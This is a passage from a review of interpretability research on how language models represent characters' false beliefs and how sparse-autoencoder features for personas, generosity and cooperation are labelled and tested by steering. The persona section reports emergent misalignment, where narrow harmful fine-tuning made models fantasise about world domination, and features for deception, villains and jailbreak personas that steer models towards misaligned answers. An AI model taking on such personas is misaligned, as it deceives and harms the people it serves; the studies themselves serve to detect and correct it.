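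The same direction had smaller effects on two other kinds of question about BigToM stories. Mistral's accuracy at predicting what a character with a false belief would do rose from 0.30 to 0.40. Its accuracy at inferring a false belief from the character's action rose from 0.22 to 0.38, but its accuracy at inferring true beliefs fell from 0.91 to 0.73.

### Ten random tokens

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the probing to the residual streams of 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models. Probes for the true state were almost perfect, and reached 95% even on Pythia-70M. Such a high score on a tiny model is suspicious. In the Noor story, the true statement always names the milk introduced last, so a probe could get this label right even if the model hadn't followed the story.

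Probes for the character's belief were less accurate, reaching at best about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. Training a model for chat raised their accuracy by up to 29 points. Their accuracy also changed with edits to the prompt that should not matter. It fell when the researchers added ten random tokens before the statement, added a belief statement from another story, or specified that the statement referred to the end of the story. It rose when the story spelled out what the character had believed at first. Probes for the true state remained accurate under all these changes.

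A fall in a probe's accuracy on altered prompts would make it unreliable as a monitor, whatever the cause. The fall doesn't show that the model's own representation is brittle unless a new probe trained on the altered prompts also does worse.

Bortoletto and colleagues argue that the probes do not rely on spurious patterns, because probes trained on randomly shuffled labels performed at chance. This control is weaker than the random-tag task for parts of speech, where a probe could score well by memorising. If every example gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new examples, so the control would give the same result whether or not the original probes relied on surface cues.

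The same researchers computed a steering vector by averaging the difference between activations on stories followed by a desired belief statement and those followed by an undesired one. It worked much better than steering individual heads. In Llama-2-13B-chat, the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose from 47% to 91%, and the vector also helped with the other two kinds of question. Bortoletto and colleagues interpret it as a direction for taking another agent's perspective. But it also improved answers about stories in which the event changed nothing relevant, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the drink. Those stories contain no false belief to track, so the vector may partly be a direction for choosing the right answer.

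### Training called steering

*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) uses "steering" to mean training small add-on weight matrices in a model's early layers, rather than adding a fixed direction. One copy of the model reads a dialogue, and a second copy receives the first copy's activations and answers questions about what each speaker believes, wants and intends. Training adjusts the first copy until the second answers correctly.

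Before any training, the second copy answered best when it received activations from the first few layers. The researchers conclude that models encode theory of mind mainly in early layers, whereas Zhu and Bortoletto found characters' beliefs in the middle ones. A simpler explanation is that early activations still resemble the text, so the second copy may be recovering the dialogue from them and inferring the answers itself. This would explain why its accuracy with first-layer activations was mostly close to that of the unmodified model.

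The training did improve the models' replies in negotiations over food, water and firewood. Human judges rated how well the replies took account of the other speaker's state of mind on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.165 to 0.485 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.140 to 0.565 for Qwen2.5-7B. Training adapters across all layers of the second copy on the same kind of questions helped less. However, all the trained alternatives also learned from questions about mental states, so the comparison cannot show whether questions about other facts in the dialogue would have helped as much.

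### Looking back to what a character saw

None of these studies explains how a model works out the answer. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism, based mainly on experiments with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the stories it uses, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and the question is what one of them believes a container holds.

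According to the researchers, the model first tags each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It then stores the tags of each drink's character and container at that drink's token. When the question arrives, the model copies the tags of the character and container mentioned in the question to the last token. Attention heads use these to find the drink with matching tags and retrieve that drink's own tag, such as "second drink". A later lookup uses this tag to fetch the word "coffee". The researchers call each lookup a lookback. It works much like a pointer in a computer program, which stores the location of a value instead of the value itself.

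A patching experiment supports the idea of a pointer. Suppose the right answer to the original prompt is "coffee", the second drink in its story. The researchers took the last token's activation from another prompt, where the right answer was the first drink, "tea". Inserting this activation into the original prompt after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea". Inserting it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but not the right answer to either prompt. At those layers, the activation evidently carried "first drink" rather than the name of a drink.

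Another lookback handles what a character could see. If the story states that Bob can observe Carla, the model should attribute her knowledge to him, and otherwise it should answer "unknown". Patching the sentence about who can see whom changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when both were patched. This would be expected if the model has to match a tag at the question with a tag at the sentence. Because the stories had only two characters, Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what the match retrieves.

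Each container in these stories is filled only once, so nobody holds a false belief. The experiments separate knowledge from ignorance, although the researchers report that the mechanism also appears on BigToM. The lookups also have no obvious connection to minds, since matching tags would work just as well for a question about who filled what.

### One slot for the value, a switch at the question

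*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examines where a language model separates what a character believes from what is true. A typical prompt is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

Their intervention is a form of activation patching restricted to a small subspace, a set of a few directions. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length one, then

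$$h \rightarrow h + VV^\top(h' - h)$$

replaces the part of the activation $h$ that lies in this subspace with the corresponding part of $h'$, from a prompt with another colour. The researchers trained $V$, with the model itself frozen, so that the swap would change the answer to the other prompt's colour.

They first did this at the token that carries the colour. A subspace trained to change the answer about Anna's belief also changed the answer about reality, and one trained on reality also changed the answer about her belief. The effect on the untrained answer was 89 to 95% as large as the effect on the trained one, except in OLMo-2-7B, where it was 85% in one direction of transfer. So this subspace, which they call the value slot, holds a colour without marking it as believed or real.

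A linear probe at the same token would have suggested the opposite. From the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on, it perfectly distinguished colours in belief clauses from those in reality clauses, presumably because words such as "believes" come just before. Although the probe can read this information at that token, the slot that controls the answer doesn't contain it.

The separation happens at the last token of the question, in a second subspace that the team calls a router. To find it, they took part of an activation from a prompt about someone's belief about another object in a third colour, such as green, and inserted it into a question about the cup that the model would otherwise answer with "red". The answer changed to "blue", Anna's believed colour, in every case, so the inserted part selects which value to report rather than supplying "green" itself. A separate router selects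 reality, and swapping the two routers recovered at most 28% of the effect.

The researchers also removed the routers from ordinary runs to check that the model normally uses them. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router reduced correct answers about beliefs from 95.6% to zero, and removing the reality router reduced correct answers about reality from 100% to 2.2%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect.

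The prompts rule out two shortcuts that could imitate belief tracking. A model could repeat the most recent colour, so the order of the clauses was random. It could also copy the only colour in the text, so both colours always appeared. The second precaution matters because, on a harder task about what one character thinks another believes, a model with 3 billion parameters was right 94% of the time when the prompt contained one colour and 28% when it contained two. The worked examples given to base models also used different verbs and sentence templates from the test items. Replacing colours with materials gave a similar transfer of 94% in Qwen2.5-14B.

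All the prompts are still short and formulaic, and one secondary check failed in the Qwen models, on what the router should leave unchanged. Steele and colleagues also tested beliefs the model must infer, such as what colour Carol thinks a cup is when she saw Anna paint it blue but did not see Ben paint it red. Changing whom Carol saw changed the answer in about 99% of cases. Inferred and stated beliefs mostly shared one slot, but only inferred beliefs required this extra step.

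The word "belief" may be too narrow even for the router. A companion paper by the same team, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), reports a shared router and the same kind of slot for counterfactual, fictional and temporal contexts, such as what would be the case or what used to be.

### Outdated photographs and copied lists

Psychologists have long compared false beliefs with outdated photographs. If someone photographs a food truck and the truck then moves, the photograph no longer shows where the truck is, but nobody need hold a false belief. In people, an area of the brain behind the right ear responds more to false beliefs than to such photographs, which many researchers take as evidence of specialised machinery for thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues ran the same comparison on language models and added a third task, in Python.

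| Task | The old value remains | The value updates |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees the truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before it moves | Alice sees the truck move |
| Photograph | The photographer takes the picture before the truck moves | The photographer takes the picture after it moves |
| Code | `b = a.copy()`, then `a` changes | `b = a`, then `a` changes |

In the code task, `copy()` creates a separate list that keeps its old entries, whereas `b = a` gives the same list a second name.

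In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time, at the last token, with its output from a paired prompt. They measured the effect on the margin

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(\text{alternative answer}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{correct answer})$$

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. Each increase of 1 in the margin (the alternative answer's logit minus the correct answer's) multiplies the odds of the alternative against the correct answer by about 2.7.

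Some pairs differed only in whether the old value remained, some only in the correct answer, and some in both. The heads that mattered for the first kind lay mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those for the second in layers 36 to 46. When both properties changed, the effect of each head was close to the sum of its two separate effects, with a correlation of 0.98 across all 1,920 heads. The model seems to detect that something is out of date in one step and retrieve the answer in another. Gemma-2-27B-it showed the same pattern.

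The heads that detect a departure from reality, which Sahin and colleagues call divergence heads, were largely the same in all three tasks. Heads' effects on belief prompts correlated at 0.76 with their effects on photograph prompts and at 0.90 with their effects on code. Most heads do almost nothing in any task, so these correlations depend on a few dozen heads with large effects, but they do indicate that the tasks mostly share those heads.

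A head could matter in two tasks but do different things in each, so the researchers also steered the model. They chose 22 divergence heads from the belief task and computed difference-of-means directions for these heads separately on each task. The table shows each direction's effect on a task as a share of the effect of that task's own direction.

| Prompts steered | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Code direction |
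|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% (20.9 logits) | 111% (23.2 logits) | 75% (15.6 logits) |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

Directions from photographs moved answers about beliefs more than directions from beliefs did. Even the directions from code shifted the margin by 15.6 logits, which multiplies the odds by about six million. Assigning the same directions to the wrong heads moved the margin by less than 1 logit, so general disruption does not explain the result.

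Transfer to the other two tasks was much weaker, at 23 to 68%. Some of that gap comes from the method, because Sahin and colleagues fitted each task's own direction on the same prompts they used to test it, which inflates the 100% figures. The photograph directions had no such advantage on beliefs, so their success there is more striking. However, the belief and photograph stories share three scenarios (a food truck, dyed hair and a library book) that don't appear in the code task, so part of the transfer between the stories could come from the shared material.

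The researchers then tested how the first step influences the second. They computed the difference between false- and true-belief prompts in the residual stream after layer 41, just before a group of 26 retrieval heads. Subtracting this difference from false-belief prompts made the heads attend more to the object's current location than to the old one, and adding it to true-belief prompts did the reverse. The answers changed less than the attention did. Adding the difference lowered accuracy on true-belief prompts from 92.9% to 64.4%, while a random direction lowered it to 85.8%. Subtracting it lowered accuracy on false-belief prompts only from 96.9% to 94.2%.

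In all three tasks, the old value comes before the new one. The stories mention the old location first, and Python code has to create a list before changing it. The heads might therefore signal "use the earlier value" rather than "this representation is out of date". Sahin and colleagues varied which list entry the question asked about, and found that the divergence heads tracked whether the list was a copy far better than they tracked the answer's exact position. That does not separate being out of date from being mentioned earlier, but randomising the order, as Steele and colleagues did with their clauses, would do so.

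### Why belief stories alone cannot settle the label

One can write out what a contrast between true and false beliefs leaves in a direction. Let $d$ be +1 if a representation is out of date and −1 if it is current, let $m$ be 1 for a belief and 0 for a photograph, and suppose that

$$h = d\,u + m\,v + d\,m\,w$$

Here $u$ stands for being out of date in general, $v$ for the presence of a mind, and $w$ for whatever is special about false beliefs. In belief stories $m$ is always 1, so the difference of means is $2(u + w)$. The term $v$ cancels because true and false beliefs both involve a mind. In photograph stories, the difference is $2u$.

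A researcher who used only belief stories would find $u + w$, could steer the model's answers with it, and would probably call it a false-belief direction. They could not tell from those stories how much of the effect came from $u$. Suppose the answer depends only on $u$, and that $w$ is perpendicular to $u$ and half as long. If both directions are scaled to the same length, as they were by Sahin and colleagues, the belief direction would move the answer $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.89, times as far as the photograph direction. The measured ratio was 20.9/23.2, or 0.90. Other explanations would fit this number too, but the example shows how a direction found from photographs can steer answers about beliefs better than one found from belief stories. It also shows that the model could represent something specific to false beliefs without using it for the answer.

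The experiments don't rule out belief-specific computation elsewhere in the model, because Sahin and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs only at the last token, after the model had read the whole story. Inferring from "Alice drives past and is unable to see the truck" that she missed the move differs from noticing that a photograph was taken before it. Prakash and colleagues traced information about who can see whom to much earlier layers, at the sentence that describes it. Nobody has tested whether the model also uses that step for photographs or code.

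Each of Sahin's questions also concerns a single character with a single belief. Keeping Alice's belief apart from Bob's, or tracking what Alice thinks Bob believes, may require mechanisms that questions about photographs don't. Desires and intentions are also a separate matter, because wanting a taco isn't a representation that can be out of date. Sahin and colleagues state that failing to find belief-specific heads does not show that none exist.

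### The missing evidence from sparse autoencoders

Almost all the evidence on how models handle false beliefs comes from probes and interventions, and none of the studies described here used an SAE. Steele and colleagues cite work showing that disturbing certain small sets of weights harms performance on theory-of-mind tasks, but weights are not SAE features.

SAEs may be poorly suited to showing how a model tracks who believes what. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that some SAE features may stand for concepts, some for whole propositions and some for attitudes such as goals and uncertainty. But an SAE produces a list of active features, and a list containing "Anna", "Ben", "belief", "blue" and "red" does not specify who believes what. If Prakash and Steele are right, the model keeps track of this by matching tags between tokens and by selecting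 a value when the question arrives, and a list of features at one token could easily miss both.

A search for such features would probably use contrastive selection on true- and false-belief stories, which cancels $v$ and keeps $u$, as the difference of means does. A feature for outdated information would then rank highly, and a language model given only the belief stories that activate it most would label it "false belief". Checking whether the feature is also active on outdated photographs and copied lists would expose the mistake.

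## Personas and cooperation: testing a feature's label by steering

Labels like "false belief" usually come from the texts that activate a feature. Steering can test these labels. If a feature labelled "flattery" really represents flattery, strengthening it should make the model flatter people. Researchers have used this test most for features that concern a model's character, such as malice, generosity or willingness to cooperate.

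### Safety features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extended SAEs from small research models to a commercial one, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs on its middle layer, the largest with about 34 million features. They found features for lying, power-seeking, sycophancy, bias, biological weapons and security flaws in code. Many features responded to the same idea in several languages, and in images as well as text.

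"Scaling Monosemanticity" sets two tests for a feature's label: the concept should be present whenever the feature is active, and changing the feature should change the model's behaviour to match. For four features with simple meanings, Claude 3 Opus graded how well about 1,000 activations each fitted the label. Strong activations fitted closely and weak ones less so. How reliably a feature is active when its concept is present matters just as much for a detector, but was harder to measure.

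The researchers warned against reading too much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A model needs some representation of deceit to predict the next sentence of a crime novel, so it would probably have a deception feature even if it never deceived anyone.

### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, for instance by fantasising about world domination. This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, later showed that bad training data in other narrow domains has the same effect. It also found emergent misalignment under reinforcement learning and in models without safety training.

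The team used an SAE to find out what the harmful fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They first selected the features whose activations changed most, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) explain in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They then steered with these features and graded the model's answers for misalignment. Selecting features this way makes the search manageable, but it excludes any feature whose activation hardly changed, however strongly that feature affects behaviour.

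This search found several "misaligned persona" features, and one labelled "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Adding it made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduced the misalignment. The feature's activation also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before sampled answers showed any problem. That would help when harmful answers are too rare to appear in a sample. But the test compared whole models, and the misaligned ones had all been trained in similar ways. It doesn't show that the feature would flag a single harmful reply, or a model that had become misaligned in another way.

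OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that had become less active after the harmful training. Many of these concern answering questions or giving advice. Strengthening them restored good behaviour, but steering with them could cause little misalignment, whereas steering with the persona features could do both. OpenAI interprets the persona features as drivers of misalignment and the others as protective. However, strengthening an advice feature may only make the model write ordinary advice, which a grader will rate as aligned whether or not the persona has changed.

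Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open models. Harmful training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could make misaligned models behave nearly normally again. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the features come from such stories, but only retraining without them could show that they are the cause.

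Sarcasm fits awkwardly in this group because a sarcastic model may recommend something terrible without "meaning" it, and a grader may count the answer as misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that earlier work on activations found persona and style entangled. It also argues that a direction taken from an already misaligned model may describe the misalignment without having caused it. It therefore extracts its persona subspace before any harmful training, and compares interventions on that subspace with interventions on random subspaces of the same size.

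### One set of prompts, two models

Most directions so far came from comparing two sets of prompts in one model. The persona studies instead compared two models on one set of prompts, $P$, as Anthropic did when it looked for test awareness. With $h(p)$ for the original model's activation on prompt $p$ and $h'(p)$ for the fine-tuned model's, the direction is

$$\mathrm{mean}_{p \in P}\,\bigl(h'(p) - h(p)\bigr)$$

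The prompts' format and topic largely cancel out, leaving whatever the fine-tuning changed. The main risk of a confound therefore comes from the training data rather than the test prompts. A model trained on bad medical advice may have become misaligned, but it may also have learned to write shorter answers, use more medical vocabulary or sound more confident.

In a partial replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, researchers fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice and, separately, on good medical advice as a control. They ranked 131,072 features by how closely their directions matched the change caused by the bad advice, then used automatic labels and steering tests to pick ten from the top 200. One of the Llama features was most active on jailbreak prompts asking the model to play an evil character, and one of the Qwen features on fictional villains such as Sauron.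 Removing a model's ten features substantially reduced its misaligned answers, though not to zero, and left its text coherent.

Training on the good medical advice also strengthened many of the same features, though by less, which surprised the researchers. They suggested, with very low confidence, that chat training normally suppresses these features and that almost any further training weakens the suppression. An increase in a "villain" feature is therefore not enough to show that the training data was harmful.

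The second fine-tuned model makes it possible to subtract the effect of medical training itself. Suppose training on bad advice shifts the average activation by $t + m$ and training on good advice shifts it by $t + 0.4m$, where $t$ is the effect of any medical training and $m$ is the misaligned persona. Subtracting the original model's average from the bad-advice model's gives $t + m$, which still contains the irrelevant $t$. Subtracting the good-advice model's average instead gives $0.6m$, which is smaller than $m$ but has the same direction.

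The replication used medical questions, so it could have missed a persona that appears only in conversations about power. Once each model writes its own answer, the texts differ again and surface cues return, so the replication took activations from the last token before the answer. However, that position may favour features for what the model is about to write, and one of the Llama features was indeed active just before discriminatory quotations.

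The SAE's training data also limits which features can be found. SAEs trained only on general text yielded substantially fewer relevant features than SAEs trained on chat, which agrees with the refusal experiments on Qwen.

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, don't use a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features. The researcher first names a trait, such as sycophancy. The model then answers the same questions under system prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, and the vector is the difference in mean activation between the two sets of answers. This method can't miss a trait because a dictionary lacks a feature for it, but it also can't discover a trait that nobody has named. As with probes trained on instructed lies, the vector may partly represent obeying an instruction to act badly, or the wording of the resulting answers.

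### Giving money away in the Dictator Game

In the Dictator Game, one player receives money, here usually $100, and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, used the game to look for features behind altruistic choices in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They told the model that it was either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The generous version gave 49.1% on average and the selfish version 22.1%. Without either word, the model gave 46.4%, so most of the difference comes from the word "selfish".

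They projected the difference in activation at the prompt's last token onto each SAE feature's direction. To avoid depending on one wording, they repeated this with eight variations, such as other amounts of money or "egoistic" instead of "selfish". They kept only features that ranked highly and pointed the same way every time, and selected the top 2,048 across the model's 32 layers.

Zhang and colleagues then labelled features "System 2" if they were relatively more active on mathematics and other multi-step problems, and "System 1" if they were more active on tasks such as judging sentiment or stereotypes. Under the generous prompt, replacing the values of the 328 System 2 features with those from the selfish prompt reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap. Doing the same with the System 1 features reduced giving by 1.0 point, and with randomly chosen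 unclassified features by 0.6.

For the transfer test, the researchers combined the System 1 and System 2 features into one steering vector and applied it to prompts without a persona. The vector had consistent effects in several other games. In the Trust Game, where the amount sent triples and the recipient may return some of it, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money. Adding the vector raised this to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered it to 2.8%. Contributions to a shared fund rose and fell in the same way, as did offers in the Ultimatum Game, where a second player can reject the proposed split and leave both with nothing.

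This is real transfer between games, but in every game, as in the original, the model answers with a number and the larger number counts as more generous or fair. The same is true of all nine pairs of prompts used to choose the features. A vector that just pushed the model's answer up from zero towards a half would therefore produce much the same results.

Some of the features fit this explanation well. One System 2 feature most strongly promotes the tokens "zero" and "0", and another promotes "split" and "50". Their activations came from the token just before the answer, where one would expect features for the number the model is about to write.

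The Ultimatum Game results also cast doubt on the label "altruism". Adding the vector raised the smallest offer that the model would accept as the second player. A purely generous player would accept any offer, because a rejection costs both players money. Zhang and colleagues reasonably describe the change as fairness-oriented. If so, "altruism" is the wrong label. A preference for larger numbers explains the result equally well.

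They checked whether the vector changes numbers in general, using three arithmetic puzzles such as how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more. Steering barely affected the answers. But each puzzle has one correct answer, and steering that shifts an open choice may be too weak to change the result of a calculation. A more direct test would be to ask the model how much of the $100 it would *keep*. Adding the vector should lower that number if it represents generosity and raise it if it represents larger numbers.

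### Cooperation under the name "green"

In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) steered models playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two partners each choose an investment project, either "green" (cooperate) or "blue" (defect). If both choose green, they earn $5 each, and if both choose blue, they earn $3 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose blue earns $7 and the other earns nothing.

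The model had to choose in the fourth round, after each of the 64 possible histories of the first three. For Gemma 2B, Chojnacki added and subtracted each of the 2,339 SAE features active somewhere in the prompt, which required almost 300,000 simulated games. The table gives the average probability of defection for some of the features singled out as notable.

| Feature | Model | Defection, feature added | Defection, feature subtracted |
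|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Gemma 2B | 23% | 95% |
| Sacrifice | Gemma 2B | 22% | 69% |
| Environment | Gemma 2 2B | 34% | 84% |
| Environment | Llama 3 8B | 42% | 95% |

Chojnacki included the feature for the word "green" to check that steering worked. In this prompt, the word "green" counts as cooperation, and a feature for environmental topics may well promote that word. This could explain the result for "environment", which Chojnacki presents as an unexpected concept common to both model families. The feature for "trust", which one would expect to matter in this game, changed the probability of defection by only about 3 points.

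Swapping which colour means cooperate would separate a feature's effect on cooperation from its effect on writing "green". If a feature adds $c$ to the log-odds of cooperating and $g$ to the log-odds of writing "green", its total effect on cooperation is $c + g$ when green means cooperate and $c - g$ when blue does. The average of the two is $c$. Nguyen and colleagues balanced the answer letters in their probe's training data for the same reason. Chojnacki does not report swapping the colours.

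Chojnacki considers a Llama 3 feature for good-faith and bad-faith dealings the most promising one for alignment. The abstract gives a 28-percentage-point drop in defection from steering with it, but this compares adding the feature with subtracting it, where one produced 47% defection and the other 75%. The unsteered model defected about 70% of the time, so steering lowered defection by at most about 23 points. The text and the appendix table also differ on whether adding the feature produced the 47% or the 75%. The correct version can't be inferred from the label, because the feature is active on both good faith and bad faith.

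Chojnacki hypothesises that the feature would also encourage cooperation outside this game, but did not test this in another game. Chojnacki chose steering strengths at which "green" and "blue" together kept nearly all the probability, so the model was still playing the game. The altruism study by Zhang and colleagues lacks this safeguard. It averaged only over valid numbers among the ten most likely tokens, which would hide any growing tendency to write something else.

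### Labels that fit the input but not the effect

Each of these studies treats steering as a test of what a feature means, but the result can depend on how strongly the feature is steered. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that researchers usually steer with one feature at one typical strength, and that other settings can contradict the label. One example is a Qwen3-1.7B feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it is most active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model about its nature and counted the answers that contained a disclaimer.

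| Steering strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Adding a disclaimer feature should produce more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. Instead, when steered at +500, the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. But the text had also deteriorated. Only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering, though the usual automatic check for broken text found nothing wrong.

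A feature in Gemma 2 2B, also labelled as relating to AI disclaimers, gives cleaner evidence. Subtracting it at a moderate strength reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share written as "we" from 6% to 100%. The text remained as varied as normal. The label describes when the feature is active, but nobody would have predicted the switch to "we" from it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found no other clean case among the 50 top-ranked Qwen features, so it is unclear how common such switches are. They cite a study which found that features that respond strongly to a concept rarely promote it strongly.

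They also subtracted three Qwen features at once: the disclaimer feature, one for the philosophy of mind and one for wonder. Subtracting any one at the same setting left recipes and car-repair instructions intact. Subtracting all three sometimes left only a template, such as a soup recipe that lists its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+". The three labels give no reason to expect that the model needs these features to write a recipe.

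Strong steering damages text whatever the direction, so they compared steering with the three features to steering with 50 random directions. At the strength they used, both kinds of steering turned the activation by about 50 degrees and lengthened it by half or slightly more. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers with the three features and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. Five other sets of three features never produced it in 360 answers, though they damaged the text in different ways. The effect therefore depends on which features are used, but steering with one feature at a time would not have revealed their combined effect.

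### Coffee, coffins and tennis

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with Llama 3.1 8B and the ready-made Llama Scope SAEs. The basic method worked. A coffee feature from layer 18 responded to mentions of coffee in English, German and Japanese, and adding it changed the drink the model named as its favourite from a margarita to coffee. Features for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also behaved as their labels suggested.

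Other features had misleading labels. One from layer 29 was automatically labelled "references to coffee", but it was also active on "coffin". When the researchers subtracted it from a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Both results suggest that the feature represents the letters "coff".

The right steering strength varied unpredictably. Adding a tennis feature at strength 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the favourite became tennis only at strength 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at strength 5 but tea at 6. Steering tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and had little effect in late layers. Across all layers, more than 150 features had labels that mentioned coffee, and three with identical labels behaved differently.

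Ronge and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so the examples show that failures are easy to find but not how frequent they are. They also fixed the random seed, so some of the odder results, such as soccer at strength 1, could be accidents of sampling that would disappear in an average over many answers. They argue that even a few easily found failures matter for a method meant to control models in safety-critical settings.

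### When SAE steering works

AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, had given SAEs a poor result: even simple baselines steered better. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reached a much more favourable result on the same benchmark. A judge, itself a language model, rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the intended concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

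$$\frac{3}{1/r_{\text{fluency}} + 1/r_{\text{instruction}} + 1/r_{\text{concept}}}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. A feature therefore scores badly if its label is wrong, because the concept never appears, or if the steering is so strong that the text becomes incoherent.

Jørgensen and Hansen used a different method to choose features, labels and strengths. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured how well its activity predicted each tag, and kept the 50 best matches per site after filtering out rare tags and features with little direct effect on the output. They tuned the strength separately for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all.

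On several sites, the selected features in Gemma 2 9B scored about as well as LoRA, a method that trains small additional weight matrices. They still did worse than asking for the topic in the prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking labels than for products.

Removing the filter for effects on the output made little difference. For these features, a label based on what activates the feature usually also described what it causes well. This seems to contradict the work on steering grids, but the two studies examined different kinds of feature. The effect of a baseball feature matches its label if baseball comes up in the answer, whereas a disclaimer feature concerns how a model presents itself, which can change in many ways.

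Differences in how the studies selected features explain much of the remaining disagreement. Ronge and colleagues used automatic labels and looked for failures, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches. The features Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones, even with the original automatic labels. Steering can work well when researchers choose a feature carefully, check its label and tune the steering strength, but features picked from a public dictionary by their labels often steer poorly.

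These results don't show that steering works equally well for traits such as deceptiveness. AxBench measures whether a concept appears in the text, so a deception feature could get the top score by making the model write a clear, honest essay about lying.
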